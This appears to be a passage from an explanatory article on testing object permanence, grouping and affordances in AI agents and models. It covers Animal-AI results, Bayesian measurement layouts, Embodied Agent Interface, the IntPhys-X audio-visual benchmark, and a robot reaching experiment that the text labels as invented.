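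| Tasks passed (%) | Cups, visible | Cups, hidden | Grid, visible | Grid, hidden | Chick, visible | Chick, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 47 | 61 | 71 | 69 | 71 | 68 |
| Rule-following agent | 42 | 11 | 58 | 4 | 68 | 49 |
| Dreamer, trained on visible rewards | 1 | 0 | 70 | 6 | 41 | 21 |
| Dreamer, also trained on some hidden rewards | 6 | 7 | 21 | 6 | 27 | 25 |
| PPO, trained on basic tasks | 5 | 0 | 28 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
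| Random agents | 13 | 7 | 9 | 3 | 7 | 3 |

Voudouris and colleagues conclude that only the children showed robust evidence of permanence, and the grid tasks support this best. When the holes were shallow, the Dreamer agent trained on visible rewards got 70% of the rewards, about the same as the children, so it could evidently see the reward, steer to it and drop into the hole. When the holes were deep enough to hide the reward, it got 6%, while the children's score hardly changed. Part of the drop could be due to training, because this agent had trained on every visible grid task and none of the hidden ones. But the agent that had also trained on some hidden rewards did no better on the hidden tasks.

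The same Dreamer agent's 0% on hidden cups is almost no evidence about object permanence, because the agent also failed when it could see the reward, scoring only 1%. The children's 47% on visible cups is also a poor guide to their abilities, since they played only one task of that kind.

Success can be just as ambiguous. The rule-following agent passed 49% of the hidden chick tasks without any memory of the reward. It went round any wall in its way and sometimes found the reward behind one. These passes would have counted towards an overall score for permanence.

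Combining different kinds of task helps rule out such strategies. An agent that always goes to where it last saw the reward will do well on cups and grids, but not when the lights go out before the reward turns left or right. An agent that always looks behind the largest wall will pass many chick tasks, but this rule won't help when there are three equal walls or a floor full of holes. An agent that does well on all three kinds is much more likely to be keeping track of the reward.

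### Measurement layouts

Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, developed a systematic way to make this sort of comparison, which they call a measurement layout. It describes what each task demands, such as how far away the reward is and how long it stays hidden. It treats the agent's abilities as unknowns and uses formulas to link the demands and abilities to the probability of success.

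A simplified layout for fetching a hidden reward might have only two abilities. Let *N* be the agent's navigation ability in metres and *M* its ability to keep track of a hidden reward in seconds. If the reward is *d* metres away and has been hidden for *t* seconds, then

P(success) = σ(*N* − *d*) × σ(*M* − *t*), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>).

The function σ is close to 1 when an ability is well above the demand, 0.5 when they are equal, and close to 0 when the ability is well below. The two terms multiply because the agent needs both abilities, so a good memory doesn't help an agent that can't reach the reward.

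Suppose agent A is good at steering but quickly loses track of hidden things (*N* = 7, *M* = 3), and agent B is the reverse (*N* = 3, *M* = 7).

| Task | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m away, hidden for 1 s | 88% | 88% |
| 5 m away, hidden for 1 s | 78% | 12% |
| 1 m away, hidden for 5 s | 12% | 78% |
| 5 m away, hidden for 5 s | 10% | 10% |
| Average | 47% | 47% |

The two agents have the same average, so a leaderboard would rank them equally. But on a new task with the reward 7 metres away and hidden for one second, A would succeed 44% of the time and B about 2%.

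In practice, researchers see only the successes and failures and must infer the abilities from them. If an agent passes both tasks with the short delay and fails both with the long one, the formula gives that pattern a probability of about 54% for A and 2% for B. The pattern is therefore about 26 times as likely if the agent has A's abilities as it is if the agent has B's. Burden and colleagues do the same calculation over the whole range of possible abilities, using many more tasks and including random errors and biases such as a tendency to turn right. Unlike most methods in psychology, this one can estimate a single agent's abilities without comparing it with a large group.

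The researchers first applied a simple layout to 68 agents entered in the 2019 competition, using 69 tasks. For agents that had passed between 20% and 70% of the tasks, the layout predicted results on new tasks better than the agents' average success did. But nobody knew the agents' true abilities, so the researchers could not directly check the layout's estimates of those abilities.

The researchers therefore invented 30 agents and simulated their results on cup, grid and chick tasks. One team designed the agents, and another had to work out from the results what they were like. Some were "Achilles heel" agents, which could keep track of hidden objects but had a particular weakness, such as falling into lava. Others were "fraudsters", which went to wherever they had last seen the reward. The second team described about three-quarters of the agents correctly. It identified most of the Achilles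 heel agents but missed both fraudsters, and rated their object permanence as highly as that of a perfect agent.

The mix of tasks explains this failure. The fraudsters' rule works on the cup and grid tasks but not on the chick tasks, which made up only 36 of the 586 permanence tasks. An agent that failed all 36 and passed everything else would still get 94% of the permanence tasks right. The statistics could not make up for having so few tasks that distinguish the rule from real permanence.

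A layout can also lead researchers to attribute a failure to the wrong ability. One agent usually failed when a wall was bright green. The layout didn't include colour, so the second team thought the agent was slightly bad at avoiding lava. Another agent had a poor memory, and because permanence depended on memory in the layout, the agent's permanence seemed worse too.

A layout assumes in advance how abilities combine, for instance by multiplying them. Its estimates can show that an agent has good memory and good navigation, but not that the agent uses what it remembers when it plans a route. To test that, researchers would have to check whether the assumed formula still holds when several demands are high at once.

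### Scenes supplied in words

Some tests of embodied agents leave out most of the object capacities. *Embodied Agent Interface* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested 18 language models on household tasks from two simulators. It divided the work into four parts: interpreting the goal, breaking it into smaller goals, choosing a sequence of actions, and predicting what each action requires and changes. It tested each part separately, using existing data or software for the others.

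The models receive the scene as a fixed list of named objects with their states and relations, such as "cabinet 1 is open" and "rag 0 is on window 3". The list already groups the scene into objects. It also supplies identity, because rag 0 keeps its name wherever it goes, and permanence, because the rag stays on the list when someone shuts it in the cabinet. Rules about which facts change after each action replace the physics of movement.

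The test covers only one object capacity, affordances, and only partly. The models sometimes failed to open a closed container before taking something out, or to make a seated agent stand up before it did something else. These are mistakes about what an agent can do in its present state. But a model could avoid all of them and still be unable to find the rag in a photograph. The results help diagnose planning problems, and Li, Zhao and colleagues do not present them as a test of perception.

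### Items that need both sight and sound

A test can also require several sources of information by making each one useless alone. *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics* (Villar-Corrales, Rust and colleagues, 2026) does this in a benchmark called IntPhys-X. In one item, a model is given the sound of a drum and has to choose between two silent videos, one with two strikes and one with three. Both videos show ordinary events, so the model can't find the answer from the pictures alone. It can't find the answer from the sound alone either, because the sound contains no information about which video is which.

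Other items of this kind involve timing, size, material and location. People averaged about 95%, and guessing would give 50%. Gemini 4 Argon and JEP-AV, a model that Villar-Corrales and colleagues trained on video and sound together, both averaged about 65%.

Some of the low scores may not be due to poor understanding. Models that accept only one channel of sound received the right-hand channel, so they lacked the difference between left and right that people can use to locate a sound. Some models also saw only a few frames per second. When people saw two frames per second, their score for matching the timing of artificial clips fell from 95% to 72%.

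In three harder tasks, the model is first shown which sounds go with which actions and then has to work out what happened from new sounds.

| Task | What the model must work out | People | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon | Which sequence of lights matches the sounds | 90% | 66% |
| Random Walk | Where characters on a grid end up | 85% | 61% |
| 3-Cups | Which cup hides a ball after the cups have moved | 84% | 51% |

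The first two tasks require both sight and sound, but they still have shortcuts. In Simon, the two options may differ at only one step, and Gemini's explanations described checking only that step in about half the items. In Random Walk, it is enough to count each kind of move, because the order of moves doesn't affect where a character ends up. Gemini's score rose to about 76% when the prompt included a hint about this.

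3-Cups has no such shortcut, and no model did better than chance. The task comes closest to testing several object capacities together, because the model must track a hidden ball and tell its cup from the others while they move. Villar-Corrales and colleagues see the result as a failure to imagine the whole sequence in order. That may be right, but Gemini's modest score on Simon suggests that Gemini also had trouble learning or recognising the sounds. If it misidentified one move, it would end up with the wrong cup even if it tracked the ball perfectly.

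A test can therefore require two senses without requiring two capacities. A model could match three drumbeats to three strikes without representing the drum as an object. IntPhys-X adds a reliable way to build items in which neither source is enough on its own, and researchers could use the same method for grouping and affordances.

### A reaching task with three independent demands

The following experiment and its results are invented for illustration. The experiment tests for functional integration by checking whether a robot uses grouping and memory to decide what it can reach.

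A bar lies on a table, pointing away from the robot, with a toy fixed to its far end. The near end is 30 cm from the robot and the far end is 90 cm away. The bar is either one piece or two 30 cm pieces that touch in the middle. The robot's arm reaches either 50 cm or 70 cm, and the robot has practised with each arm on other objects. It can pull the toy in or press a button to decline.

| | Arm reaches 50 cm | Arm reaches 70 cm |
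|---|---|---|
| Bar is one piece | Pull | Pull |
| Bar is two pieces | Decline | Pull the far piece |

With the short arm, the robot can grasp only the near half, so the right decision depends on whether the two halves are joined. With the long arm, it can get the toy either way. A robot would be right in three of the four cases if it always pulled, pulled only when the bar was one piece, or pulled only when the arm was long. Researchers should give credit only when all four decisions in a set are right, so that each of these rules scores zero. Random choices between pulling and declining would score about 6%. Researchers should also record the decision separately from the movement, so that a robot doesn't lose credit because its gripper slips.

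They can then vary two other demands independently:

- **Grouping.** In the easy version, the two pieces have different colours. In the hard version, the whole bar is one colour. In both, someone nudges the near end before the robot acts, and either the whole bar moves or only the near half does. They then put it back, so that in the hard version the final pictures are identical.
- **Hiding.** The bar either stays in view or disappears behind a low screen after the nudge. The robot can reach under the screen. The delay before it acts is the same in both versions, so that the hidden bar doesn't also require a longer memory of the nudge.

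Suppose three robots produce these results.

| Sets of four correct (%) | Easy grouping, visible | Hard grouping, visible | Easy grouping, hidden | Hard grouping, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 90 | 80 | 80 | 70 |
| Robot B | 90 | 80 | 80 | 10 |
| Robot C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Either difficulty alone lowers the scores of robots A and B from 90% to 80%. If the two difficulties had independent effects, the score with both would be 90 × (80/90) × (80/90), or about 71%. Robot A scores 70%, close to this prediction, which would indicate integration. It evidently uses motion to decide whether the bar is one object, keeps that information when the bar is hidden, and combines it with the length of its arm.

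Robot C might pull whenever it has the long arm and decline whenever it has the short one. It would get 75% of individual trials right, but it would not get every trial right in any set. If it could answer separate questions about how many pieces the bar has, where the bar is and how far the arm reaches, it would have those skills but not combine them. A benchmark made up only of those questions would give it a high score.

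Robot B is harder to interpret. It uses grouping to decide what it can reach, but fails when the bar is hidden and it has to rely on motion it saw earlier. Researchers could ask it how many pieces are behind the screen. A wrong answer would suggest that the robot had lost the information, while a right answer would suggest that it had kept the information but not used it when deciding whether to pull.

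Even on the easiest version, a poor score can come from the wording of the task. Liu and Lee gave Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash shell games in which the cups never moved, and both models often gave the wrong final position because they described swaps that had not happened. Both were nearly always right when the researchers asked where the ball was at the start.
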